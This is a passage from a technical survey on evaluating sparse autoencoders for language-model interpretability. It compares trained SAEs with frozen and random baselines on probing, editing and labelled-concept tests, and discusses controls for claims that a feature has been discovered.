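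In *sparse probing*, the SAEBench test described earlier, a simple classifier identifies a labeled concept using only the one or few latents that best distinguish it. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and chance is again 0.5. The concepts in this study were professions, product types and sentiment, human languages, programming languages, and news topics.

RAVEL, introduced by Huang and colleagues in 2024, tests whether researchers can use a dictionary to change one fact in a model without changing others. Karvonen and colleagues, who included the test in SAEBench, give the example of making a model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language spoken there. Researchers encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and train a mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. They decode the altered latents and put the result back into the model.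 The Cause score measures how often the intended fact changes, the Isolation score measures how often the other facts stay the same, and the final score is the average of the two. Because the mask can combine many latents, a good score doesn't require any single latent to represent a country.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) checked which of these tests involve the decoder. It shuffled the decoder vectors of a public SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, so that each latent added another latent's vector to the reconstruction. The RAVEL score collapsed, but the scores for sparse probing and auto-interpretability hardly changed, because they depend only on the latents' activations. A good result for the Frozen Decoder on either of those two tests is therefore not evidence that random decoder directions are as good as learned ones.

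### Results for each baseline

The study's abstract gives three pairs of scores, with the baseline first: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The baseline scores for interpretability and causal editing are from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, and the one for sparse probing is from the Frozen Decoder. The next table shows each baseline's results in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using BatchTopK SAEs.

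| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The Soft-Frozen Decoder does as well on editing, but it scores 0.06 lower on probing with one latent and 0.13 lower with five. The Frozen Decoder comes within 0.03 of the trained SAE on probing with one latent, but its editing score is 0.17 lower. It also leaves 43% of the variance unexplained, compared with 15% for the trained SAE.

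The interpretability results differ just as much. The Soft-Frozen Decoder averaged 0.88 in the main text, slightly higher than in the abstract, and the trained SAE averaged 0.90. This gap is small but may be real. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found a standard deviation of 0.003 when repeating a similar test with 1,000 latents. If the noise comes mainly from the choice of latents, the difference between the average scores of two samples of 200 latents would have a standard deviation of about 0.01.

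Only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 with the Frozen Encoder, so the abstract's claim of matching interpretability does not apply to the baseline whose firing patterns are closest to random.

Some of the frozen SAEs' best latents still appear to represent abstract concepts. One Soft-Frozen latent responded to words expressing kindness and another to phrases about future events and deadlines. A Frozen Encoder latent responded to the names of sports teams.

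A latent with a random direction, like the last one, can detect a grouping that the trained network learned. If the network gives the names of sports teams similar activation vectors, their projections onto any fixed direction will also be similar. With 160 of 73,728 latents active, the average latent fires on about one token in 460, so it responds only to tokens that lie unusually far along its encoder vector. For some random vectors, those tokens will all belong to one such group.

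### Other layers and statistical significance

The gaps are wider in layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B. On probing with one latent, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.806 and the best baseline 0.758. For JumpReLU SAEs, the scores were 0.813 and 0.736. In Llama 3 8B, the corresponding gaps were 0.014 and 0.030. The abstract's probing figures therefore come from one of the cases more favorable to the baselines.

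The baselines come in five versions, counting both kinds of random vector. Each version is compared with a trained SAE for two SAE types at three layers, which gives 30 comparisons. The next table shows the number of comparisons in which the trained SAE was significantly better.

| Test | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Decoder or Frozen Encoder | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 | 30 of 30 |
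| Probing, one latent | 2 of 6 | 19 of 24 | 21 of 30 |
| Editing | 0 of 6 | 20 of 24 | 20 of 30 |

Training the frozen part of an SAE therefore usually makes a detectable difference. The argument that frozen SAEs match trained ones depends mostly on the Soft-Frozen Decoder, whose decoder vectors training can still change within limits.

The lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that two SAEs perform equally well. In layer 12, the editing scores of the BatchTopK SAEs had a standard deviation of 0.049 for the trained version and 0.038 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder. With that much variation, the test could easily miss a difference of a few hundredths.

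### The floor of the editing score

A RAVEL score is hard to interpret without knowing what a useless dictionary would get. An edit that changes nothing would score 0 for Cause, because the intended fact stays the same, and 1 for Isolation, because the other facts do too, for an average of 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues do not make this calculation, but one of their baselines comes close to this case. On Llama 3 8B, the JumpReLU Frozen Decoder with covariance-matched vectors collapsed during training, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

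The editing scores of the BatchTopK SAEs look different with this floor in mind.

| Model and layer | Trained | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 19 | 0.512 | 0.509 | 0.493 | 0.492 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 16 | 0.533 | 0.519 | 0.491 | 0.492 |

In layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, even the trained SAEs score only slightly above 0.5. The baselines come close to them mainly because none of these SAEs is much good for editing there. One possible reason is that the model has already passed the relevant facts from the city's token to later tokens, so changing the city's activation vector is too late. Korznikov and colleagues cite these layers as confirmation that their results hold across layers and models, but the editing scores there provide little evidence either way.

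In layer 12, the scores are high enough to compare. If we subtract 0.5, the score for doing nothing, from each, the Frozen Encoder retains 64% of the trained SAE's advantage and the Frozen Decoder retains 25%. Without the subtraction, the Frozen Decoder's score is 77% of the trained SAE's, which makes random directions look much more useful than they are. The Soft-Frozen Decoder still matches the trained SAE after the subtraction, so the 0.5 floor does not explain its result.

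These percentages are approximate because 0.5 is not the lowest possible score. An SAE can score below it by disturbing facts that should stay the same, and one version of the Frozen Encoder scored 0.400 in layer 12. Reporting Cause and Isolation separately would reveal such cases. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports both scores for an SAE trained on whitened activations from the same layer. That SAE scored 0.698 for Cause and 0.736 for Isolation, for an average of 0.717. The Cause score shows that edits often changed the intended fact, which the average alone would not establish.

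### Chance matches in a large dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that frozen SAEs do well on probing because they have so many latents. Among tens of thousands of random detectors, a few will correlate with almost any concept, and the test selects the best one.

The Frozen Encoder is the best test of this idea because its encoder vectors are never trained. With one latent in layer 12, it gets 62% of the trained BatchTopK SAE's advantage over guessing. The idea applies less well to the Frozen Decoder, whose encoder is trained.

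Chance matches are easier to find when the activations vary mainly along a few directions. Among 73,728 isotropic vectors in 2,304 dimensions, the best match for a chosen direction has a cosine of about 0.09. If the relevant variation were confined to 100 dimensions, the best match within that smaller space would have a cosine of about 0.4. The 0.4 figure is only an illustration, since the study does not report how many dimensions matter for each concept.

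*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* provides independent support with a stricter control. Its random SAE is a random projection with an untrained encoder and decoder and the same average number of active latents as a public SAE. It still scored 0.744 on sparse probing. It did far worse than the public SAE on all six tests in the benchmark, including auto-interpretability and RAVEL, so all six were sensitive to training. But a researcher who compared the 0.744 only with the 0.5 expected from guessing might conclude that the random SAE was weak but meaningful.

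In five of the six combinations of layer and SAE type that Korznikov and colleagues tested, the trained SAE's lead over the best baseline was larger when probes used five latents than when they used one. For JumpReLU in layer 12, the lead grew from 0.002 to 0.053. They suggest that learned latents complement one another better than random ones do.

They also compared trained SAEs for CLIP, a model that relates images to text, with SAEs whose weights were all random. For each feature, they show images that activate it at different strengths. As with the saliency maps discussed earlier, readers have to judge the differences by eye.

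### Lazy training and the cosine limit

Korznikov and colleagues designed the Soft-Frozen Decoder to test whether SAEs learn by *lazy training*, in which a network fits its data through very small changes to its random initial weights. Such an SAE would reconstruct activations well even though its decoder vectors stayed close to their random starting points.

Some of the evidence comes from the early training of one JumpReLU SAE. Explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of the training steps and 0.82 after 10%, compared with 0.86 at the end. At both early points, most decoder vectors were still fairly close to their starting directions, with cosines concentrated near 0.8 at the 10% point. The directions were compared only within the first tenth of training, so these measurements do not show where the vectors ended up.

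*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* gives a reason to be cautious about such early measurements. With limited compute, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the decoder vectors from different runs are barely more alike than random ones. An early plateau in explained variance therefore doesn't show that the decoder is close to fully trained.

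Korznikov and colleagues also offer a probability argument. The Soft-Frozen Decoder can represent a feature's exact direction only if that direction has a cosine of at least 0.8 with one of the starting vectors. For a single random vector in 2,304 dimensions, the probability of this is at most

exp(−2304 × 0.8² / 2) ≈ 6 × 10⁻³²¹

Multiplying by 73,728 latents still gives less than 10⁻³¹⁵. The paper concludes that the baseline must get its scores by combining nearly random directions with tiny adjustments.

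The arithmetic is right, but it only rules out exact alignment. A cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees. A decoder vector at this limit can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6v

where r is its starting direction and v is any unit vector at right angles to r. In 2,304 dimensions, a feature's direction is nearly at right angles to almost every starting vector. Almost every latent can therefore turn far enough to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any feature.

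The best-placed latent can do a little better. The cosine between a feature's direction and a random starting vector has a standard deviation of 1/√2304, or about 0.021. The largest of 73,728 such cosines is typically about 4.3 standard deviations above zero, which is 0.09, or an angle of 84.8 degrees. Turning by 36.9 degrees towards the feature leaves

cos(84.8° − 36.9°) = cos 47.9° ≈ 0.67

With the shortcut from the token-embedding example, the result is 0.68. These figures are not from the paper, but they follow from its settings. A cosine of 0.67 is about 32 standard deviations above the average for two random directions in this space, but below the 0.8 that Korznikov and colleagues required for recovery in their synthetic experiment. A Soft-Frozen latent can therefore be much closer to a feature's direction than a random vector would be and still be a poor copy of it.

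The later version of the study adds experiments with stricter cosine limits of 0.9 and 0.95. The next table shows the same calculation for these experiments.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest turn | Best cosine with a chosen feature, typical latent | Best cosine, best-placed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0° | 0 | 0.09 |

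Downstream scores fell only a little under the stricter limits. This weakens the objection that the 0.8 limit was too loose, because at 0.95 even the best-placed latent cannot get close to a chosen feature. High scores on these tests evidently do not require accurate decoder directions.

The dictionaries do seem to need some movement in their decoder vectors, however. With isotropic vectors and no movement, the BatchTopK editing score in layer 12 is 0.562, compared with 0.728 under the 0.8 limit. If the score barely falls between limits of 0.8 and 0.95, most of the loss must occur between 0.95 and 1. At 0.95, the learned part of a decoder vector can still be 31% as long as the whole vector. That part appears to account for much of the improvement over no movement, so Korznikov and colleagues' description of the adjustments as "vanishingly small" is misleading. The encoder vectors have no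 limit, which by itself could explain high scores for interpretability and probing.

Comparing training runs is a more direct test of whether ordinary SAEs are lazy. If every decoder vector stayed near its random start, two SAEs with different starts would have almost no features in common. But Paulo and Belrose, cited in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that runs on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports higher figures in its Gemini experiments, where 92% of directions had a match in another run with 512 latents, 87% with 4,096 and 55% with 32,768.

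Many decoder vectors therefore end up in directions that depend on the data. The share falls as dictionaries grow, and Korznikov and colleagues used dictionaries with at least 73,728 latents, so lazy training may describe a larger share of their decoder vectors. But a feature that doesn't recur across runs may still have moved far from its starting point. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), features that differ between runs often span much the same subspace, which suggests that the SAEs learned the same structure but divided it up differently.

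### From doubts about SAEs to doubts about the tests

Like Heap and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues changed their conclusion between versions. The February 2026 abstract concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". A first-person summary posted with that version on Hugging Face went further, describing SAEs as barely better than random baselines. The abstract listed by ICML reports the same three pairs of scores but concludes that the evaluation metrics are "insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features".

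The change is partly one of emphasis. The February paper already stated that it was not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm, and the online summary also described the metrics as too weak. But showing that SAEs fail to decompose a model, unlike showing that the metrics are too weak, requires an independent way of knowing the right decomposition. The experiments on real activations don't provide one, so they cannot establish how many of the trained SAE's features are wrong.

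These results show that an SAE with a heavily restricted decoder can get nearly the same interpretability score as a trained one and an equal editing score. This supports the later conclusion, but more strongly for some metrics than others. Explained variance was higher for the trained SAE in every comparison, and RAVEL usually separated trained SAEs from fully frozen ones. However, the synthetic experiments showed that an SAE can score well on explained variance without finding the right features.

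The later version also includes a checklist for researchers who propose a new type of SAE and want to use standard metrics as evidence of meaningful features. They should train all three baselines with the same data and settings as the new SAE, and evaluate them on every metric that supports the claim. Where possible, they should repeat the comparison with several random seeds, and they should interpret the gap on each metric separately instead of giving the SAE a single pass or fail.

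The checklist specifies covariance-matched vectors for the Frozen Decoder, the combination that collapsed on Llama 3 8B with JumpReLU. Researchers who follow it should therefore check that each baseline has trained properly, since beating a collapsed one proves very little. Training the baselines takes a moderate amount of compute for models of this size. Each SAE took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, so adding the three baselines raises the total from 12 hours to 48 for each seed.

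## Comparisons with untrained networks on known labels

A latent can get a high auto-interpretability score with any accurate description, however simple. Researchers can avoid this by fixing a list of labels before they look at the dictionary and scoring latents only on how well they match those labels. Sparse probing works this way, but the studies described so far applied it only to trained networks. Several other studies have compared trained and untrained networks on fixed labels, and most found a much larger gap between the two than the Pythia experiments did.

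### Board positions from lists of moves

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, took their labels from chess and Othello. They used two small language models, each with eight layers and 512-dimensional activation vectors. One was trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The models receive only a list of moves, but the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, which suggests that it keeps track of the position.

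Each label is a yes-or-no statement about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, which gives 768 labels. Othello has two colors of disc, which gives 128.

*Coverage* measures whether each label has a latent of its own. A latent counts as "on" when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. For every label, the researchers find the latent with the highest F1 score, and then average over the set G of all labels:

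coverage = (1/|G|) Σ max F1(latent, label), summing over the labels in G

*Board reconstruction* measures how well the latents together predict the board. On 1,000 games, the researchers list, for each latent, the labels that are true at least 95% of the time when it is on. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a piece is on a square whenever any latent listed for that label is on. The score is the F1 of the predicted board, averaged over positions. A latent for a common arrangement of pieces can therefore help predict several squares, even though it is not a good detector of any single piece.

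The SAEs used activations from the sixth layer. The table gives the best results for each kind of network, along with results for linear probes, which are classifiers trained on the true labels.

| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
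| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The reconstruction scores separate the trained networks from the random ones almost completely. The coverage scores are harder to interpret because a useless latent can score above zero. A latent that is always on has a recall of 1, and its precision is the share π of positions in which the label is true, so it sets a floor of 2π/(1 + π) on the label's best F1. At most 32 of the 768 chess labels can be true at once, so the floor averages no more than 0.08 in chess. An Othello board fills up from 4 discs to 64, so about 27% of its labels are true in an average position and the floor is about 0.4. Coverage is therefore a weak test in Othello, where the random network scored below the floor and the trained one only about 0.1 above it. Reconstruction does not have this problem, because an always-on latent would almost never reach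 95% precision.

The random Othello network's reconstruction score of 0.08 is about what its SAE would get by recognising only the last move. The player who has just moved must have a disc on the square named by the current token, so a single-token latent predicts that disc with perfect precision. If there are N discs on the board, predicting only one of them gives an F1 of 2/(N + 1), which averages 0.08 as N goes from 5 to 64. This calculation is not in the paper, and the match could be partly luck. In chess, the activations come from the token just before white's move, where the notation has a move number and a full stop. That token gives no information about where the pieces are, which fits the lower score of 0.01.

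The fixed labels also helped distinguish between SAEs of different sizes. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on the usual measures, sparsity and how well they preserved the model's predictions, but the larger ones had better coverage and reconstruction when measured against the labels.

The comparison includes probes only for the trained networks, so the random networks' scores could be low either because their activations contain little information about the board or because the SAEs failed to isolate it. Even on the trained networks, the SAEs scored well below the probes, which shows that they can miss information that is present.

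### Biological labels in protein models

Protein language models treat a protein as a text whose tokens are amino acids, of which there are 20 standard types. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs with about 10,000 latents on each of the six layers of ESM-2-8M, a small protein language model. They compared the latents with 433 labels from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. The labels cover binding sites, structural patterns and functional domains (parts of a protein with a particular function).

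Simon and Zou calculated recall as the share of domains in which a latent fires at least once. Recall over individual amino acids would have been too strict for these labels. For example, one latent fires at two positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain in the test set and nowhere else. These domains are hundreds of amino acids long, so the latent's recall over amino acids is only 0.011 and its F1 is about 0.02, despite perfect precision. Calculating recall over domains raises its F1 to 1. Simon and Zou counted a latent as matching a label if its F1 was above 0.5 in both a validation set and a held-out set.

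In the trained model, up to 2,548 SAE latents per layer matched a biological label, and together they covered up to 143 labels. At most 46 neurons per layer matched a label, covering 15 labels. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new SAEs, no latent matched any of these labels, but hundreds still matched individual types of amino acid.

The lenient recall makes this result more convincing. A detector for leucine, a common amino acid, would fire somewhere in almost every domain, so its recall would be close to 1 for many labels, but it would also fire throughout the rest of the protein, which would lower its precision. With perfect recall, F1 exceeds 0.5 only if precision is above one third, and none of the amino-acid detectors reached this for any biological label. The count uses a fixed cut-off, though, so we cannot tell from it whether the shuffled model had many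 weaker matches.

*RumiFold* (2026), a study of a language model that predicts protein structure, makes a similar comparison but randomises the dictionary instead of the network. Of the 16,384 latents in its trained SAE, 13.7% matched a Swiss-Prot label, compared with 1.1% (about 180 latents) for an untrained dictionary. Random directions in a trained network can pick up groupings that the network has learned, as the frozen latent for sports teams did, so this control does not show what an untrained network would contain.

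A latent can also match a label because it tracks position in the sequence. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that predict which J gene, one of several interchangeable gene segments, encodes part of an antibody. They counted a latent only if its F1 exceeded that of an always-on latent by more than 0.2. Some of the latents that passed only marked positions that vary little between antibodies. Amplifying these latents individually did not reliably make the model generate more antibodies with that J gene. A transformer normally receives information about position along with its tokens, so similar latents might also appear in an untrained network. The always-on baseline corrects for how common a label is, but measuring how many matches depend on learning would require a comparison with a network with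 random weights.

### Word categories in single dimensions

In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) looked for features without training an SAE. They kept only the sign of each entry in the residual stream and defined a feature as a set of entries whose signs tend to agree for all the words in a category.

They tested 175 categories, including animals, emotions and professions, with 50 hand-picked tokens for each. Every token went through the model on its own, after a marker for the start of the text. The score of entry d for a category is

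score = (1 + |p⁺ − p⁻|) / 2

where p⁺ is the share of the category's tokens for which the entry is positive, and p⁻ is the same share for the rest of the vocabulary. If an entry is positive for 80% of animal words and 30% of other tokens, its score is 0.75, which is the level at which the study counts a category as detectable.

The next table gives the score of the best entry, averaged over categories. The best of several thousand entries will separate even 50 random tokens to some extent, so the chance score is above 0.5. Nalagatla and colleagues estimated the chance score from 100 random sets of tokens in each trained model, and the table gives the score that only 5% of those sets exceeded.

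| Model | Trained | Untrained | Random token sets | Categories detectable when untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0.646 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0.631 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 0.651 | 11 of 175 |

The untrained Qwen and Gemma models scored no better than random sets of tokens, and the untrained Mistral model scored only slightly better. A search without predefined categories found nothing in the untrained Qwen and Gemma models. In the untrained Mistral model it found one feature, which grouped "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding".

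The exact figures are uncertain because each untrained model used a single random seed, and the study's main results give higher scores for the same trained models (0.874, 0.877 and 0.854). The two sets of scores probably come from different settings. The gap between trained and untrained models is still much larger than these discrepancies in Qwen and Mistral, and somewhat larger in Gemma.

Nalagatla and colleagues conclude that the doubts about SAEs on untrained networks do not apply to their method, but the labels may matter more than the method. An untrained network gives "cat" and "dog" unrelated vectors, so an SAE could easily have a latent for each word, but nothing would lead it to form one for animals in general. It would probably fail on these categories too. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train SAEs on the same untrained models and score them on the same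 175 categories.

The control also randomises the whole network, including the embeddings. In the trained Gemma and Qwen 4B models, all 175 categories were already detectable in the embeddings. The gap between the trained and random networks therefore shows that training matters, but doesn't show that training the layers matters. A network with trained embeddings and random layers, like one of the Pythia versions, would test the layers better.

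### Chemical properties in an untrained network

A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, found that training a network that designs molecules step by step made almost no difference to how well linear probes could predict molecular properties from its vectors. The training rewarded molecules with a high score for drug-likeness, a standard formula based on properties such as size and polarity. The researchers extracted a 256-dimensional vector for each of 32,054 molecules from the trained network and from an untrained network of the same design, then trained linear probes to predict eleven properties from each set of vectors.

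The untrained network scored within 0.036 of the trained one on every property. For drug-likeness, the probe explained 0.581 of the variance using the untrained network and 0.586 using the trained one. The untrained network was slightly better for molecular size and weight. Probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance, so the original scores were not due to memorisation.

These probes differ from dictionary features because a probe learns from the labels and can combine small contributions from all 256 entries to predict them. An SAE learns its latents without labels, and each latent must match a property by itself. An untrained network can therefore support an excellent probe for a property even if its SAE has no latent for it.

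A S and colleagues also trained an SAE, but only on the trained network's vectors. It had separate latents for molecules containing fluorine, chlorine, bromine, iodine and boron. They say the obvious next control is an SAE trained on the untrained network. Similar latents might well appear in that SAE too, since each atom's type is part of the network's input.

The probe result is convincing for these properties, though the study used only one random initialisation. Training still had an effect, since the trained network generates molecules with high rewards and the untrained one cannot, but the probes do not measure whatever makes this possible.

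### Reading a label or computing it

These differences may arise because an untrained network does well when the label can be read from its input and badly when the label has to be computed. A readable label depends on one input item or a simple total of several. To compute a label, the network must combine items according to a rule. For example, to determine whether a knight is still on f3, it has to find the move that put the knight there and check that no later move removed it.

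| Label | What determines it | Result for the untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Type of amino acid | The current token | Hundreds of matching latents |
| Properties of a molecule | The atoms and bonds in the input | Probes within 0.036 of the trained network |
| Category of a word | The current token and its meaning | 0 to 11 of 175 categories detectable |
| Biological role of part of a protein | A pattern of many amino acids | No matching latents |
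| Position on a board | The whole list of moves | Reconstruction of 0.01 in chess and 0.08 in Othello |

Most of the table fits this explanation, but word categories fit less easily. Recognizing "cat" as an animal requires only one token, so the network does not need to combine anything across a text. However, the random vector for "cat" contains no information about its category. The comparison therefore depends on whether the input vectors already carry the label in a form that a simple detector can use. The vectors in the molecule study do, because they describe each atom's chemistry, while those in an untrained language model carry only the identity of each token.

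Drug-likeness is also a mixed case. Its formula is nonlinear, so a linear probe can capture only part of it. Even a probe on a long list of standard chemical measurements scored only 0.612. Drug-likeness was the reward in training, but training did not make it noticeably easier to read from the network. Training may therefore add a computed label to the activations only if the network's task requires it, as predicting legal moves requires the board position, and only at the layers where the network uses it.

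The boundary is also gradual, because a random network combines its inputs to some extent. Attention with random weights mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one, so the activation vector after 20 moves probably contains faint traces of many of those moves. A supervised probe might use these traces to guess which squares are occupied, even if no SAE latent corresponds to a square. Linear probes on the random chess and Othello networks would show how much of the board position their activations contain.

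### Sparsity and scoring as alternative explanations

Heap and colleagues explain the contrast between board games and language differently. Concepts in language are often sparse, and the researchers expect this sparse structure to correspond to meaning. Their example is "serendipitous", which rarely appears. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork (one knight attacking two pieces at once), need not be rare. SAEs are designed to find sparse structure. With text as input, they would therefore find meaningful features in almost any network that preserves its input, but they would not with chess games.

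But "serendipitous" is also a single word, so a random network should do well on it under either explanation. Proteins provide a better test because their readable labels are common. Each amino acid takes up one position in 20 on average, while an active site covers only a few positions in a protein. If rarity explained the results, the shuffled model's SAEs should have found active sites more easily than amino acids, but they found only amino acids. Word categories also suggest that rarity is not enough. In Mistral's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, a category of 50 makes up less than 0.2%, yet very few categories were detectable in the untrained model.

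The average chess label is true in at most 4% of board positions, which makes it rarer than a typical amino acid. However, up to 32 chess labels are true at once, while each position in a protein has exactly one amino acid. This overlap could still make the board harder for an SAE, especially in Othello, where as many as 64 of the 128 labels can be true at once.

The scoring could also account for much of the contrast. Heap and colleagues scored written explanations, while Karvonen and colleagues scored matches with a fixed list. An SAE trained on the random chess network might have many latents for particular symbols in the notation. A language model could describe those latents accurately, but none would count towards coverage of the board. Similarly, the shuffled protein model's amino-acid latents would be easy to explain in words even though they match no biological label. Scoring the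 same random networks both ways would show how much of the difference comes from the scoring and how much from the subject matter.

Researchers could separate the effect of sparsity from that of the need for computation by giving a random network the board directly. They could assign a random vector to each combination of piece and square, add the vectors for the current position, and pass the sum through the network. The labels would be true exactly as often as before, but the network would no longer have to work them out from the moves. If the SAE then recovered many of the labels, the need for computation would explain most of the earlier failure. If it still recovered almost none, the number of labels true at once would be the more likely cause. Even if computation were the main obstacle, the SAE might not score perfectly, because 32 pieces in 512 dimensions would produce interference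 of about 0.25. That is slightly more than in SynthSAEBench, where no type of SAE detected the features perfectly.

A similar test with text could look for a latent that detects whether a token lies inside exactly three unclosed brackets. This property is rare, but a network has to count brackets to detect it. If sparsity were enough, an SAE on a random network should have such a latent, but if the property has to be computed first, only a trained network's SAE should have one. Researchers would also need a linear probe on the random network to tell whether the SAE had missed the information or the network had never represented it.

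## What a discovery claim must show

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on a language model's activations for news headlines and reports a feature for economic inequality. The report could mean that "economic inequality" is a good description of when one latent fires. It could also mean that the model learned the concept in training, that the model uses the concept to produce its output, or that economic inequality affects how many people click on a headline. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

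Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note recent calls for claims about networks' inner workings to be falsifiable and reproducible. A claim is falsifiable if some possible result would refute it. The next table gives a control and a refuting result for each of the four.

| Claim | Control | Result that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The description fits the latent | Score the latent with a description of some other latent | The wrong description scores as well as the right one |
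| The feature exists because of training | Repeat the whole analysis on networks with random weights | The random networks yield an equally good match for the concept |
| The network uses the feature | Change the latent's activation, then make equally large changes along other directions | Changing the latent affects the output no differently from the other changes |
| The feature reveals something true and new about the texts | Label fresh texts for the concept without using the network, and look for the same pattern with simpler methods | The pattern disappears in the fresh texts, or a simple word count also finds it |

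### Applying the controls

Scoring a latent with the wrong description is a useful control because a scoring model can sometimes answer correctly without using the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines fuzzing tests of GPT-2 Small features on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. A stored test has 20 snippets that activate the feature and five that do not, so answering "yes" every time would be right in 80% of cases. The activating snippets are 17 tokens long and centered on the strongest activation, which puts it on the ninth token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked was right on almost every item and beat the language models that were given the descriptions.

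On snippets without this cue, shuffled descriptions scored near zero, while the real ones still helped. A cue like this probably does not explain why Heap and colleagues got similar scores for trained and random networks, because it would also have raised their control network's scores, which stayed at chance.

A stricter way to test a description is to replace the latent's real activations with ones predicted from the description, then check whether the network still works. Paulo and Belrose report mostly negative results when they tried this.

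To test whether training produced a particular feature, a researcher should compare it with the best match in each random network's dictionary, as the board-game study did. Average scores are not enough, because the researcher found the feature by choosing the best match for a concept among thousands of latents. The researcher also has to decide which part of the network to randomise, because a network with trained embeddings and random layers can do a good deal that an untrained network cannot. Zhong and Andreas (2024), cited by Heap and colleagues, trained only the embeddings of random transformers and found that the networks learned surprisingly good algorithmic skills.

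Testing whether a model uses a feature requires changing the feature in the trained network, but the model may still use the feature even if the change has no effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of interpretability research, gives a small example. An input X is either 0 or 1, two internal units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1.

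Setting A or B alone to 0 never changes the output, because the other still has the right value. A researcher who switched off one unit at a time would conclude that the network uses neither. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 shows that this is wrong, because the output becomes 1. A latent that seems to do nothing when removed may therefore have a backup, and only a wider range of interventions can rule this out.

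### True of the text but not of the model

A feature from an untrained network can still lead to a sound discovery about text. Suppose an SAE on an untrained network has a latent that fires on the word "why" and whose activation predicts how many clicks a headline gets. The researcher names the concept, then searches 10,000 new headlines for the word without using the network, and finds that headlines with "why" get more clicks.

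Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that once someone has named a concept, people or a language model can label the texts for it directly, without the activations. The pattern in the headlines is real whether a trained network, a random one or a colleague suggested it.

The same result is no evidence that the network learned anything, because the word "why" was in the input and the network's random vectors only kept it distinct from other words. Likewise, if a trained network's latent leads to a true finding about headlines, the finding does not show that training produced the latent or that the model uses it.

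A finding can also be true of the model but not of the world. A model that predicts illness from medical notes might rely on a phrase that only one hospital uses. A latent for that phrase would be a correct finding about the model, but a doctor would be wrong to treat the phrase as a symptom. Peng and colleagues propose using SAEs to find such spurious clues, where the aim is to learn about the model rather than about medicine.

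### The dead salmon test

The salmon in the title comes from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. They had deliberately run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. With a 5% threshold, 1,000 tests of pure noise produce about 50 false alarms.

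*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the effect in BERT, an early transformer language model, with random weights. Some principal components of its activations correlated with whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these correlations. But a random network can also do much better than guessing because its activations preserve information from the input, and the correction would not solve this harder problem.

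The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on B networks with random weights and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks with T ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

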